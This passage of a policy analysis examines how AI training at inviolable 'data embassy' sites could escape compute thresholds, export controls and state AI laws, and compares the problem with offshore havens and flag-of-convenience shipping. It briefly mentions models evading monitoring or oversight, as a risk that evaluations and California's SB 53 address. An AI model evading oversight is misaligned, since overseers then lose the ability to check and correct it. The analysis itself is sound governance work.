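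A million simultaneous users would need about 560 racks and 72 MW. Different assumptions could change these results severalfold, but a company selling a model to the public from inside an embassy site would still need a large hall, while a ministry or a team of engineers could use the same model from one rack. One rack could also run 1,800 AI agents at the same time instead of serving 1,800 people, which is more than enough for a cyberattack or a research programme.

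### Why a small site can still matter

Legal thresholds are based on the compute used to make a model, while the calculation above covers only what the building could supply. The two figures can differ widely when only part of the work happens on the site.

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it by other methods, such as rewarding it for solving problems (post-training). Post-training can add a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and attributed this to OpenAI's emphasis on post-training. It added that GPT-5's total was probably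 higher once experiments were counted.

A closed site could receive a model pretrained elsewhere and do only the post-training. SB 53 counts the compute for the original run and the developer's later changes together, so the model might be well over the threshold even if the site supplied only a small part of the compute. An assessor should therefore ask about the site's capacity, whether the operator will bring in existing weights, and who made them.

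Inference, the work of running a finished model, weakens thresholds in another way. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that agents' measured capability changes when testers let them use more compute on a task. A model that looked harmless when tested with little compute might do more in a data hall with spare chips, and its training compute count would not change.

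Developers can also split one training run across several sites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were both trained across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI. Legal thresholds count all the compute used to train a model, however many buildings share the work, but each host sees only its own portion. Ten halls of 18 racks each could together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if the connections were good enough, yet each host would see only about 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. To know the total, a host needs the guest to declare the whole run, including sites in other countries.

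Anthropic's disclosure has already prompted an argument about how much compute limits can achieve. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, calls the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that a developer using this year's better methods would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.

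Even if Nesov is right, his figure gives a host only limited reassurance, because it corresponds to the 23 MW hall, or to as little as 5 MW on the newest chips at 8-bit precision. Both are well below the size at which Epoch AI finds sites easily. Better algorithms would reduce the figure further.

Developers are now looking for other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that this measure does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic would instead combine several measures, including tests of what the finished model can do and whether it can escape monitoring, and would give independent evaluators access to developers' internal processes.

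That would catch models that a compute threshold misses, but it would make embassy status a more serious obstacle. A host can estimate compute from a power supply and a list of chips, but evaluators need access to a model to test its capabilities, and whoever controls an inviolable site can refuse that access.

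## Finding which other governments keep authority over the site

When a host gives up its right to enter a data hall, other governments keep whatever authority they have over it, because a treaty between two states does not bind a third. Suppose a Gulf state agrees that its officers will not enter a hall that a foreign ministry leases. An American company runs the hall, the chips are American designs, and the developer plans to sell the model in Europe. Without sending anyone to the site, the US government can still question the company and restrict its supply of chips, and the EU can demand documents from the developer once the model is on sale there.

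### The operator's home state

A state can apply its rules to its own companies abroad and punish violations at home, where the companies have their offices, bank accounts and executives. It could therefore require a company to report a training run at a data embassy abroad. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An official should check which duties the home state has in force now, because inspectors get no documents under a power the state has not used.

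The company that runs the data centre may be a better source of information than the developer, since it knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a foreign government could reach a site through such a company. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, searched by hand where the answer was unclear, and checked every entry themselves. By the third quarter of 2024 they had 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

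| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The fairly few sites that American companies run are the expensive ones. Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, which few projects disclose. They combine this with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the rest, the American government would have some legal claim over about 76% of the total.

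The 76% is less reliable than the 48% because it combines Synergy's figure for hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of companies such as Amazon and Google, with money promised to a different set of projects. The 48% is also uncertain, since more than a third of the investment has no known operator. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75% of the value, so the true share within the sample could be well above 48%. But the sample misses projects that governments keep quiet, and Richardson and colleagues expect many of those to be Chinese. They also stopped collecting data before the large Gulf deals of 2025.

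For a single proposed site, the official doesn't need the averages and can ask who will operate it, though the answer needs some care. Richardson and colleagues list Equinix among the American operators, but Equinix mainly rents out space, power and connections to customers who bring their own servers. The US government could learn from Equinix how much electricity a tenant uses, but probably not what the tenant is training. Richardson and colleagues also caution that a legal claim becomes control only if the state can enforce it and the company cooperates.

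### Orders for data held abroad

The United States can compel some companies to hand over data stored in foreign data centres. In 2013 federal prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it kept in Dublin, and in 2016 an appeals court held that the law at the time did not cover them. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. A company that sells communications or remote computing services to the public must produce customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

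A prosecutor who suspected a crime involving data at an embassy site would ask an American judge for a warrant and serve it on the cloud company in the United States. The company would fetch the files over its own network, and the host's treaty would not apply. The warrant could probably cover model weights, because the underlying statute includes material that a provider's computers create by processing what a customer sent, and a training run creates weights by processing the customer's code and data.

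However, the act is a tool for criminal investigations. A regulator who only wants to know the size of a run cannot use it, and nobody can use it to halt a run or delete a copy. It doesn't require a provider to decrypt files when only the customer has the key. It also doesn't help prosecutors if the American company supplies a building and the guest runs the servers. If a developer trains its own model on its own machines, prosecutors would need to serve it with an ordinary subpoena, which can also cover documents the developer controls abroad.

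The guest or host state may forbid the disclosure. The CLOUD Act gives providers a special right to challenge an order that conflicts with the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. When the conflict is with another country's law, American judges weigh the two countries' interests under older case law, and the company may have to choose which law to break. If the customer is a foreign ministry, it will also claim state immunity for its files, and prosecutors would contest that claim only if they badly wanted the evidence.

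Richardson and colleagues note that China also has laws that make its companies hand over data wherever they store it. A guest that hires a Chinese operator therefore gives one more government a way to demand its data, regardless of its treaty with the host.

### How American export rules follow a chip

A site with a purely local operator may still depend on the United States for its hardware. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chip type they could identify.

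The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, applies its regulations to all American-origin items "wherever located". The regulations can also cover a chip made abroad, as most advanced ones are, if the factory or its main equipment depends on certain American technology. Selling a chip abroad is an export, and sending it on from one foreign country to another is a reexport. CustomsMobile's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, a copy of the federal text, defines a transfer as a change of use or user inside one country. Data embassies are most likely to run into the rule on transfers. If a ministry hands its data hall to a private developer, the American regulations treat the handover as a new transaction, even though no chip moves.

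A transaction needs a licence only if some rule requires one for that place, user or purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, states that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo needs a licence for AI chips even if its data centre is elsewhere. A shipment to Luxembourg for Estonia's own use would normally need none. Without a licence there are no licence conditions, so the US government has the least control over sites that belong to friendly countries.

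Embassies have no general exemption from US export controls. In an older answer, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that an exception called GOV lets exporters send certain items to the missions of cooperating governments in some countries. Its example is the French embassy in India, where India's classification matters as well as France's. For AI chips, the rules published in eCFR, the government's online code, before November 2026 limited the exception to American agencies and their staff. Under those rules, a French embassy that wanted AI chips in a country subject to the licence requirement would have had to apply like anyone else.

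Until last month, the rules let a Chinese developer that could not buy the chips rent them in a third country. In 2009 the bureau advised that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) narrowed the gap on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator must get the licence. Data centres that already serve such a customer must get a licence within 90 days to continue.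 Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's account, puts the threshold at 12 million TPP. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. One GB200 chip has a TPP of about 40,000, so the threshold is roughly 300 chips, or a little over four racks. That many chips could do just under 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among several halls.

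This threshold is low, and an embassy treaty gives no exemption from it. But the remote-access rule depends on who the customer is, not on what the model can do or whether anyone has tested it. If a German or Emirati developer rented ten thousand chips in the same hall to train the same model, the rule would not apply.

The chip rules also do little about model weights, although American officials can try to track the chips themselves for years. An earlier regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, created a control category for the weights of certain models, but the November rule removes it, according to Morrison Foerster.

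Other countries have not always accepted that American law applies to American goods abroad. In 1982 the European Community protested when Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and the Reagan administration dropped the measure within months. A data centre still has a practical reason to comply if it needs new chips every year, but less reason if it already has enough. Even permission to use installed chips may be provisional, since the bureau's May guidance allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using and servicing theirs "until further notice".

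### From a scrapped rule to licence-free chips in the Gulf

The Gulf's experience shows how quickly a supplier can gain or give up this kind of authority. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences worldwide and limited how many chips most countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), could buy. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The formal repeal came only with the November 2026 rule.

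President Trump was touring the Gulf that week. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* reported that the UAE would be able to buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, the Abu Dhabi company that later announced its own digital embassies. But older American rules still required a licence for every sale to the region, and approvals came slowly.

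On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, confirms the date. At 40% utilisation, 35,000 of these chips could exceed double California's 10²⁶ threshold in 90 days. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department promised to monitor them.

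The department did not say what the requirements were, so outsiders cannot tell whether G42 or Humain had to report training runs or only guard against theft and resale. Even the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that welcomed the approvals, asked the department in January 2026 to publish the requirements so that other buyers would know what to expect.

In July 2026 the administration largely stopped requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows the country's government agencies, including its armed forces, to receive the chips without a licence. It also exempts G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise. If they have not become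 American companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list. The rule covers only the UAE, so Humain still needs licences.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attacks the change, arguing that the old licences limited Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centres and that those limits ended when the licences did. The American government would also see less of what happens in the data centres, which could make it harder to protect model weights from theft. The UAE seems to have made no new security commitments in return.

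The November rule addresses part of this criticism. The July rule expressly leaves in place the bureau's separate controls on particular uses and users, and the bureau's new remote-access control is one of these. G42 would therefore need a licence to rent a Chinese company more than about 300 of the newest chips. The November rule does not restore the old licences' reporting and security conditions for smaller rentals or for customers from anywhere else.

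Whether the US government has authority over a guest's site in the UAE now depends on how the guest arranges it. Chips can be shipped without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. A foreign ministry that brought its own chips to a hall in Abu Dhabi would not be on the list, so its supplier would need a licence, and the bureau could attach conditions. If the ministry rented chips from Core42 instead, Core42 would probably be the end user and no licence would be needed. The approval for Emirati agencies does not cover their contractors or state-owned companies, so an agency that received chips for its own use would need permission to pass them to a contractor.

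### Where the model is sold

A developer has to accept the law of the places where its customers live. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based and wherever it trained the model. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold, or of knowing that it will, so the Commission may learn of a large run well before it ends. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model through technical access, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do all this from Brussels, without asking to enter the data hall. But these powers depend on the developer wanting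 to sell in Europe, and the act does not apply to systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

California's SB 53 applies to developers who have trained or begun to train a model above its compute threshold, and its definitions don't depend on where the chips are. A company with its headquarters in San Francisco therefore cannot escape the law by training in an embassy site, but California's courts would have trouble reaching a foreign developer with no office, staff or customers in the state. Covered developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company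 that size, so the law relies more on publicity and whistleblower protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, which the legislature did in 2026. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, so an official relying on either law should check that it still stands.

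### Models that stay inside the company

All three laws were easier to apply when developers sold their best models soon after training them. In November 2026 Axios reported that staff at AI companies were debating whether to keep some models for internal use only.

A company might train such a model in an inviolable hall and never sell it, but let two hundred of its own researchers use it over the network. The EU would have the weakest claim. Its act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, and the preamble exempts a developer's own model from the duties if it serves "purely internal processes". The exemption does not apply if the internal work is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. If the model wrote most of the code for a chatbot that Europeans use, the Commission could argue that it was essential to the chatbot,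 but the company would reply that its engineers could have written the code themselves. The Commission would also first need to know that the model existed, and the developer has no duty to report a model it considers exempt.

California's SB 53 comes closer to closing the gap. Its duties start with training, and a large developer's plan must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. The state would therefore learn something about the hidden model, but only what the developer had concluded, and SB 53 gives nobody a right to test the model.

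Whether New York's law applies may depend on where the two hundred researchers work. If some of them run experiments from an office in Manhattan, the company is arguably operating the model partly in New York. If they all work abroad, the law probably doesn't apply.

The revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up with billions in investment but almost no sales is not a large developer in California, so it does not have to provide summaries of internal risk. A government laboratory has no revenue in the ordinary sense. Both are among the more likely tenants of an embassy site that trains models for internal use, because a guest state might choose a start-up as its partner or use its own laboratory.

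### American data embassies as a means of control

Some commentators want to use embassy status for the opposite purpose. Just Security mentions proposals, from the time of the May 2025 deals, to make the new Gulf data centres American "data embassies", with their data under US jurisdiction. It was not known whether officials had taken up the idea or the Gulf partners would agree to it. Neither the November 2025 approvals nor the 2026 rules set up such an embassy.

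The case for a treaty is that it could do more than an export licence. A licence puts conditions on a buyer, but it does not entitle American officials to act on foreign soil. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE who, according to the Federal Register, works closely with the Emirati authorities and so depends on their cooperation. A treaty could give American inspectors standing consent to enter a data hall, read its logs and stop a computing job. It could also bar the local authorities from accessing the weights of American models. Both provisions could stay in force when licences did not, which has become relevant since July.

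Many supporters of the Gulf deals think the United States can get enough control without a treaty. The Middle East Institute expects the region's data centres to stay "anchored to the American technology stack" because each expansion will need more American chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* is less confident and wants Washington to set conditions while it still can. It suggests making the supply of further chips conditional on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese AI and on replacing Chinese cloud services in sensitive areas. An Emirati government platform, for example, runs on Tencent's cloud.

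Critics doubt that these arrangements would survive a serious dispute. Just Security points out that bargaining power shifts over the life of such deals. If AI became important enough, a Gulf state might freeze its payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. An embassy treaty would make a seizure illegal, but the host would have soldiers within a few kilometres of the site and the United States might not. A treaty also wouldn't stop missiles, and Just Security reports that they hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July.

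Critics are right that the host could seize the chips, but it would then lose its supply of new ones and much of its foreign investment. It seems more likely that the United States would obtain jurisdiction over the site and then require very little of the developer. If Washington required every large training run to be declared and tested, an American data embassy in Abu Dhabi would extend those duties to a place that lacks them. But if Washington mainly wanted to keep Chinese customers out, the embassy would exclude them without regulating the training itself. An agreement that covers only "data" might not even give the United States jurisdiction over the chips.

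The UAE also has less reason to accept an American enclave now than when it needed a licence for every shipment, because its government has not needed one since July. Washington could still gain authority without a treaty if G42 keeps its reported promise to become a mostly American-owned company. The United States would then be the operator's home state and could demand records and prosecute executives. The April 2027 deadline for G42 and Core42 is now Washington's clearest chance to insist on this.

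### Who can act, and when nobody does

The table lists what each government could do about a site that the host is not allowed to enter. "Stop supply" includes cutting off chips, services and access to customers.

| Authority | Demand information | Stop supply | Fine or prosecute | Where its authority runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest state | Yes, from its own companies and officials | Yes | Yes | It may be the developer's customer or partner |
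| Home state of the developer or operator | Yes, by subpoena, by warrant or under a reporting law | It can order its company to leave the site | Yes | The company moves, or never had access to the files |
| United States, as supplier of the chips | Through licence conditions and suppliers' checks on customers | Yes, for new chips | Yes, if the offender or its assets are within reach | No licence is needed, or the chips come from elsewhere |
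| European Union | Yes, for models on its market | It can restrict or withdraw the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The developer does not sell in Europe |
| California | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | No | Up to $1 million per violation | The developer has no real connection with the state, or has low revenue |
| New York, from January 2027 | Incident reports and safety plans | No | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | No part of the work happens in the state |

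Before it consents, a host can fill in the table with the actual names. A site with an American operator, new American chips and a model for sale in Europe has three outside authorities with some reason to watch it. The host could ask each of them in advance whether it would share what it learned, because a foreign regulator's findings are of little use to the host if it never sees them.

At the other extreme, every row is empty for a site where a guest state has its own national company train a model for its ministries and security services. The guest state is then also the company's home state and its customer. It is a friendly country, so Washington required no licence to export the chips. Nobody sells the model, so the Commission has no authority over it, and no one in California or New York works on it. The host invited the project, wants the investment and has promised not to enter.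 If the hall draws 20 or 30 MW, outsiders may not have noticed it.

This can happen without any law failing. The guest has full authority over the run and chooses not to use it. The United States could require a licence for the next shipment, but it would have to start a dispute with an ally over a model it has not seen. The host could complain that the guest has broken their treaty's purpose clause, but would then have to prove it. Each can reasonably expect one of the others to object first. A country that felt threatened by the model would have no officer, customer or contract at the site, so it would have to put pressure on the host or the guest from outside.

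## Comparing the case with earlier zones and havens

Governments have dealt with sites beyond their reach before, usually by putting pressure on the host or by cutting off something the site needed from outside. The five cases below differ in how well this worked and how long it took. They range from a start-up on a sea platform to a zone in the Philippines whose terms two governments are still negotiating.

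### HavenCo, a haven with no state behind it

In 2000 HavenCo, a company run by a group of American entrepreneurs, moved servers onto Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a principality. HavenCo offered to host data that was illegal elsewhere, out of reach of foreign courts. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) reconstructs what happened from company papers, British government files and the founders' later accounts.

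HavenCo's founders thought revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year, but the company found about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. In 2002 it told a reporter it was profitable, but Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, later admitted that it was only covering its cash costs. It had also put off large payments it owed Sealand.

Grimmelmann thinks few people wanted the service because most potential customers were better off obeying the law or ignoring it. A company that kept its emails on Sealand to avoid a subpoena still had offices elsewhere, and a court there could order it to produce the emails. He compares such customers to tax evaders with offshore accounts. A commercial AI developer is in the same position as long as it has staff and assets in a country that wants to question it. Foreign courts can rarely give orders to a guest government, however.

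HavenCo depended on outsiders for its network. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and the company providing service over it then went bankrupt, which caused a two-month outage. The backup satellite link carried 128 kilobits per second. A 2-terabyte model would take about four years to download at that speed. Britain and the United States both said they did not recognise Sealand, but according to Grimmelmann, the dot-com crash did more to cut HavenCo's links than any government.

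Foreign pressure still mattered, because Sealand's rulers anticipated it. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed to stream films from Sealand using legally bought DVDs, showing each film to one viewer at a time. The Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain, which would then press Sealand. That November, Sealand took over HavenCo under an agreement that Lackey says it broke within days. Lackey called this nationalisation, but Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes his version. The HavenCo website went offline in 2008.

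HavenCo's business plan had dismissed the risk from its host, Sealand, because the founders expected to control the platform once they occupied it. When the relationship broke down, they had no independent court to turn to. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed from too little law, since it had no enforceable protection from Sealand.

HavenCo's collapse is therefore poor evidence that data embassies will fail, because a data embassy is backed by two recognised states, with a treaty, police and a power grid. HavenCo is more useful as an example of a host restraining its tenant. Sealand's rulers did so because they cared about their own standing abroad, and a host government that supplies a data embassy's land and electricity could do the same without sending anyone inside. But it would need to know what to object to. HavenCo hoped eventually to keep customers' data encrypted even during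 processing, so that not even HavenCo could tell what they were doing, and some AI chips now come close to doing this.

### Flags of convenience and inspection in port

On the high seas, only the state where a ship is registered may normally enforce law on board. Owners can choose that state, and many fly a "flag of convenience" by registering in a country that offers low taxes or light rules but has little connection to them. American owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s, partly so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage.

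In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. European governments could not take away Liberia's right to register ships, so they concentrated on inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. Fourteen maritime authorities agreed to coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982. If inspectors find serious defects, they detain the ship until the owner fixes them. They apply the same standards to ships registered in countries that have not ratified the safety conventions, so an owner gains nothing in these ports by choosing such a flag.

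In 2025 Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and banned 19 ships, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance*. The detention rate rose from 3.81% in 2023 to 4.03% in 2024 and 4.18% in 2025, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026). The Tokyo MOU, the equivalent body for the Asia-Pacific, carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025. IAPH's *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* reports that 23,230 of them, about 65%, found deficiencies.

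A detention rate alone doesn't show whether inspection works, because it can rise when ships get worse or when inspectors get better at choosing which ones to board. The Tokyo MOU instead cites a falling casualty rate, which it finds strongly correlated with the detention rate. But it is assessing its own work, and ships have also become safer for other reasons, such as double hulls on tankers.

The effect on the registers is more convincing. The Paris MoU (2026) ranks flags on White, Grey and Black Lists according to their inspections and detentions over three years. Ships under a badly ranked flag are likely to be inspected more often, and delays in port cost money. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the classic flags of convenience, have been on the White List for years. Once a flag's poor record cost shipowners money, these registers had a commercial reason to turn away substandard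 ships.

Some owners have responded with fraud. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* describes a growing number of "false flag" ships, which fly the flag of a state that never registered them. It also reports growth in the "shadow fleet" of tankers with obscure ownership that carry sanctioned oil. Western inspectors have little power over a ship that trades only between ports that accept it.

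Port inspection is the most promising of these precedents for a state that has no rights at a data embassy. Such a state could examine whatever comes out of the site without entering it, as the European Commission can already do with models on the EU market. But a ship has to enter ports to earn money, while a company or ministry can use a model for years without offering it to anyone else. A ship inspector can also look at the engine room, whereas a regulator who tests a released model learns little about other copies or unreleased models at the same site.

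About sixty years also passed between the first American ships under Panama's flag and the Paris MoU, which came only after a disaster.

### Offshore banking and the dollar

Switzerland made it a crime in 1934 for bankers to reveal their clients' affairs, and other financial centres later offered similar secrecy. Some clients were hiding from persecution, and a great many were evading tax. For decades foreign tax authorities could do little, because they had to name the person they wanted information about and show grounds for suspicion, which was difficult when the bank held the evidence.

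The banks were vulnerable because international clients expect to make and receive payments in dollars, and most dollar payments pass through banks in the United States. UBS, the largest Swiss bank, also had a large American business to lose. In February 2009 it agreed to pay $780 million and hand over some clients' names to settle a criminal case, and that August it agreed to a process for disclosing about 4,450 accounts.

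Wegelin, Switzerland's oldest private bank, had no branches outside the country and took on some of the clients who were leaving UBS. But it moved their dollars through its account at UBS in Connecticut. American authorities seized more than $16 million from that account in 2012, and Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed, without prosecutors ever needing to enter its offices.

In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which requires foreign banks to routinely report their American clients or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. Other countries wanted the same information, and in 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a common standard. Banks now report foreign clients' accounts to their local tax authority, which automatically sends the details to the client's home country every year. Exchanges began in 2017, and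 more than a hundred jurisdictions, including Switzerland, have joined.

The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in less than ten years, but that roughly a quarter of households' offshore financial wealth still escaped tax. The international standard for sharing bank account information doesn't cover houses or land, and some banks don't report properly. The United States has never joined it, so a foreigner's money can be harder to trace in an American account than in a Swiss one.

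For AI, the closest equivalent to the dollar is the supply of advanced chips, which the United States already uses as leverage through its export rules. This leverage is weaker because banks need access to dollars every day, while chips can keep working for years once installed. The automatic exchange of tax data may be the better model, since inspectors receive the data without having to suspect anyone first. If a host likewise received a yearly count of every guest's chips, it would not have to accuse a friendly government to get one.

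Late discovery also does more harm with AI. A tax authority that learns of an undeclared account ten years late can often still collect the tax, with interest and a penalty. If an overseer takes even ten months to learn of a dangerous model, people may already have copied it.

### Próspera and the price of taking a zone back

Bank secrecy gave way to foreign pressure, but a host state sometimes reverses its own policy. Honduras first legislated for highly autonomous zones in 2011. Its Supreme Court struck the law down in October 2012, and in December Congress removed the four judges who had opposed it, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an account hostile to the zones. In January 2013 Congress amended the constitution to allow similar zones, called ZEDEs after their Spanish initials. Each could have its own tax, customs, labour and security rules, and the Supreme Court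 later created a separate common-law jurisdiction for them.

Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, was the first to open. Its American developer makes money from land and from selling what it calls "governance-as-a-service". Honduras Próspera Inc. reports in its *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025) that it raised over $166 million and attracted companies including advanced healthcare firms. The zone depended on foreign investors, who relied on Honduras's promise that the rules would last.

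That promise was unusually strong, because the ZEDE law guaranteed investors' rights for at least ten years after any repeal. The developer claims fifty. Honduras had signed an investment treaty with Kuwait that promised the zones fifty years of stability, and the ZEDE law extended any better treatment in a trade agreement to everyone operating in a zone. If the tribunal accepts this argument, a clause in a treaty with one country will have bound Honduras in its dealings with investors from another. Drafters of a data embassy law should look for clauses that extend treaty benefits in this way, known as "most favoured nation" clauses, before they promise any guest a long term.

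President Xiomara Castro took office in January 2022 after campaigning against the zones. Congress repealed the ZEDE law that April but never finished repealing the constitutional provisions. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole framework unconstitutional from the beginning, a ruling the developer says had no precedent in Honduras.

The developer had already requested arbitration in December 2022 under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. In October 2025 it asked the tribunal to restore its rights or award it $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for moral damage. That is almost ten times what it had raised, and about 4% of Honduras's annual economic output. Its experts valued the original business plan at $10.6 billion on average, but the developer isn't asking for that much. Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians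 and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* gave an earlier figure of up to $10.775 billion, which is now out of date, though IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still gave nearly the same figure in April.

The case is moving slowly. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the developer should have gone to Honduran courts first. Honduras also asked it to decide several objections before the rest of the case, including that the trade agreement's exception for "essential security" ruled out the claims. In *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), published by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, the tribunal refused to split the case because deciding whether essential security was at stake would probably need an in-depth analysis of the merits.

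A host that closed a data hall because of a dangerous model would probably rely on a similar exception, and could expect to argue for years over whether it applied. Leaving the arbitration system would not end the dispute quickly either. Honduras withdrew from ICSID in 2024, but the case continued. A new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the convention again in March 2026, and El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) gives 16 August as the date of the country's return.

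Próspera has not closed, and its developer says Honduras stopped short of forcing it to. *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) describes the zones as "legally void", yet in the same month Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor. *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office considered the appointment incompatible with Honduran law and was preparing a response. The office then filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and Próspera proposed talks.

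Honduras repealed its zone law within three months of a change of government, but removing a tenant that already had a promise of stability has taken more than four years so far. Honduras won't know how much it owes, if anything, until the tribunal rules.

The comparison with Próspera fits some AI sites better than others. Estonia could not bring an investor's claim over its data hall in Luxembourg, and either government can end the hosting agreement by giving notice. A private company in one of Saudi Arabia's proposed extended hubs would be much more like Próspera, especially if its home state had an investment treaty with Saudi Arabia. A host can protect itself by stating in the hosting agreement that stopping an undeclared or dangerous training run is not a breach and does not require compensation.

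### The Luzon zone and a request refused early

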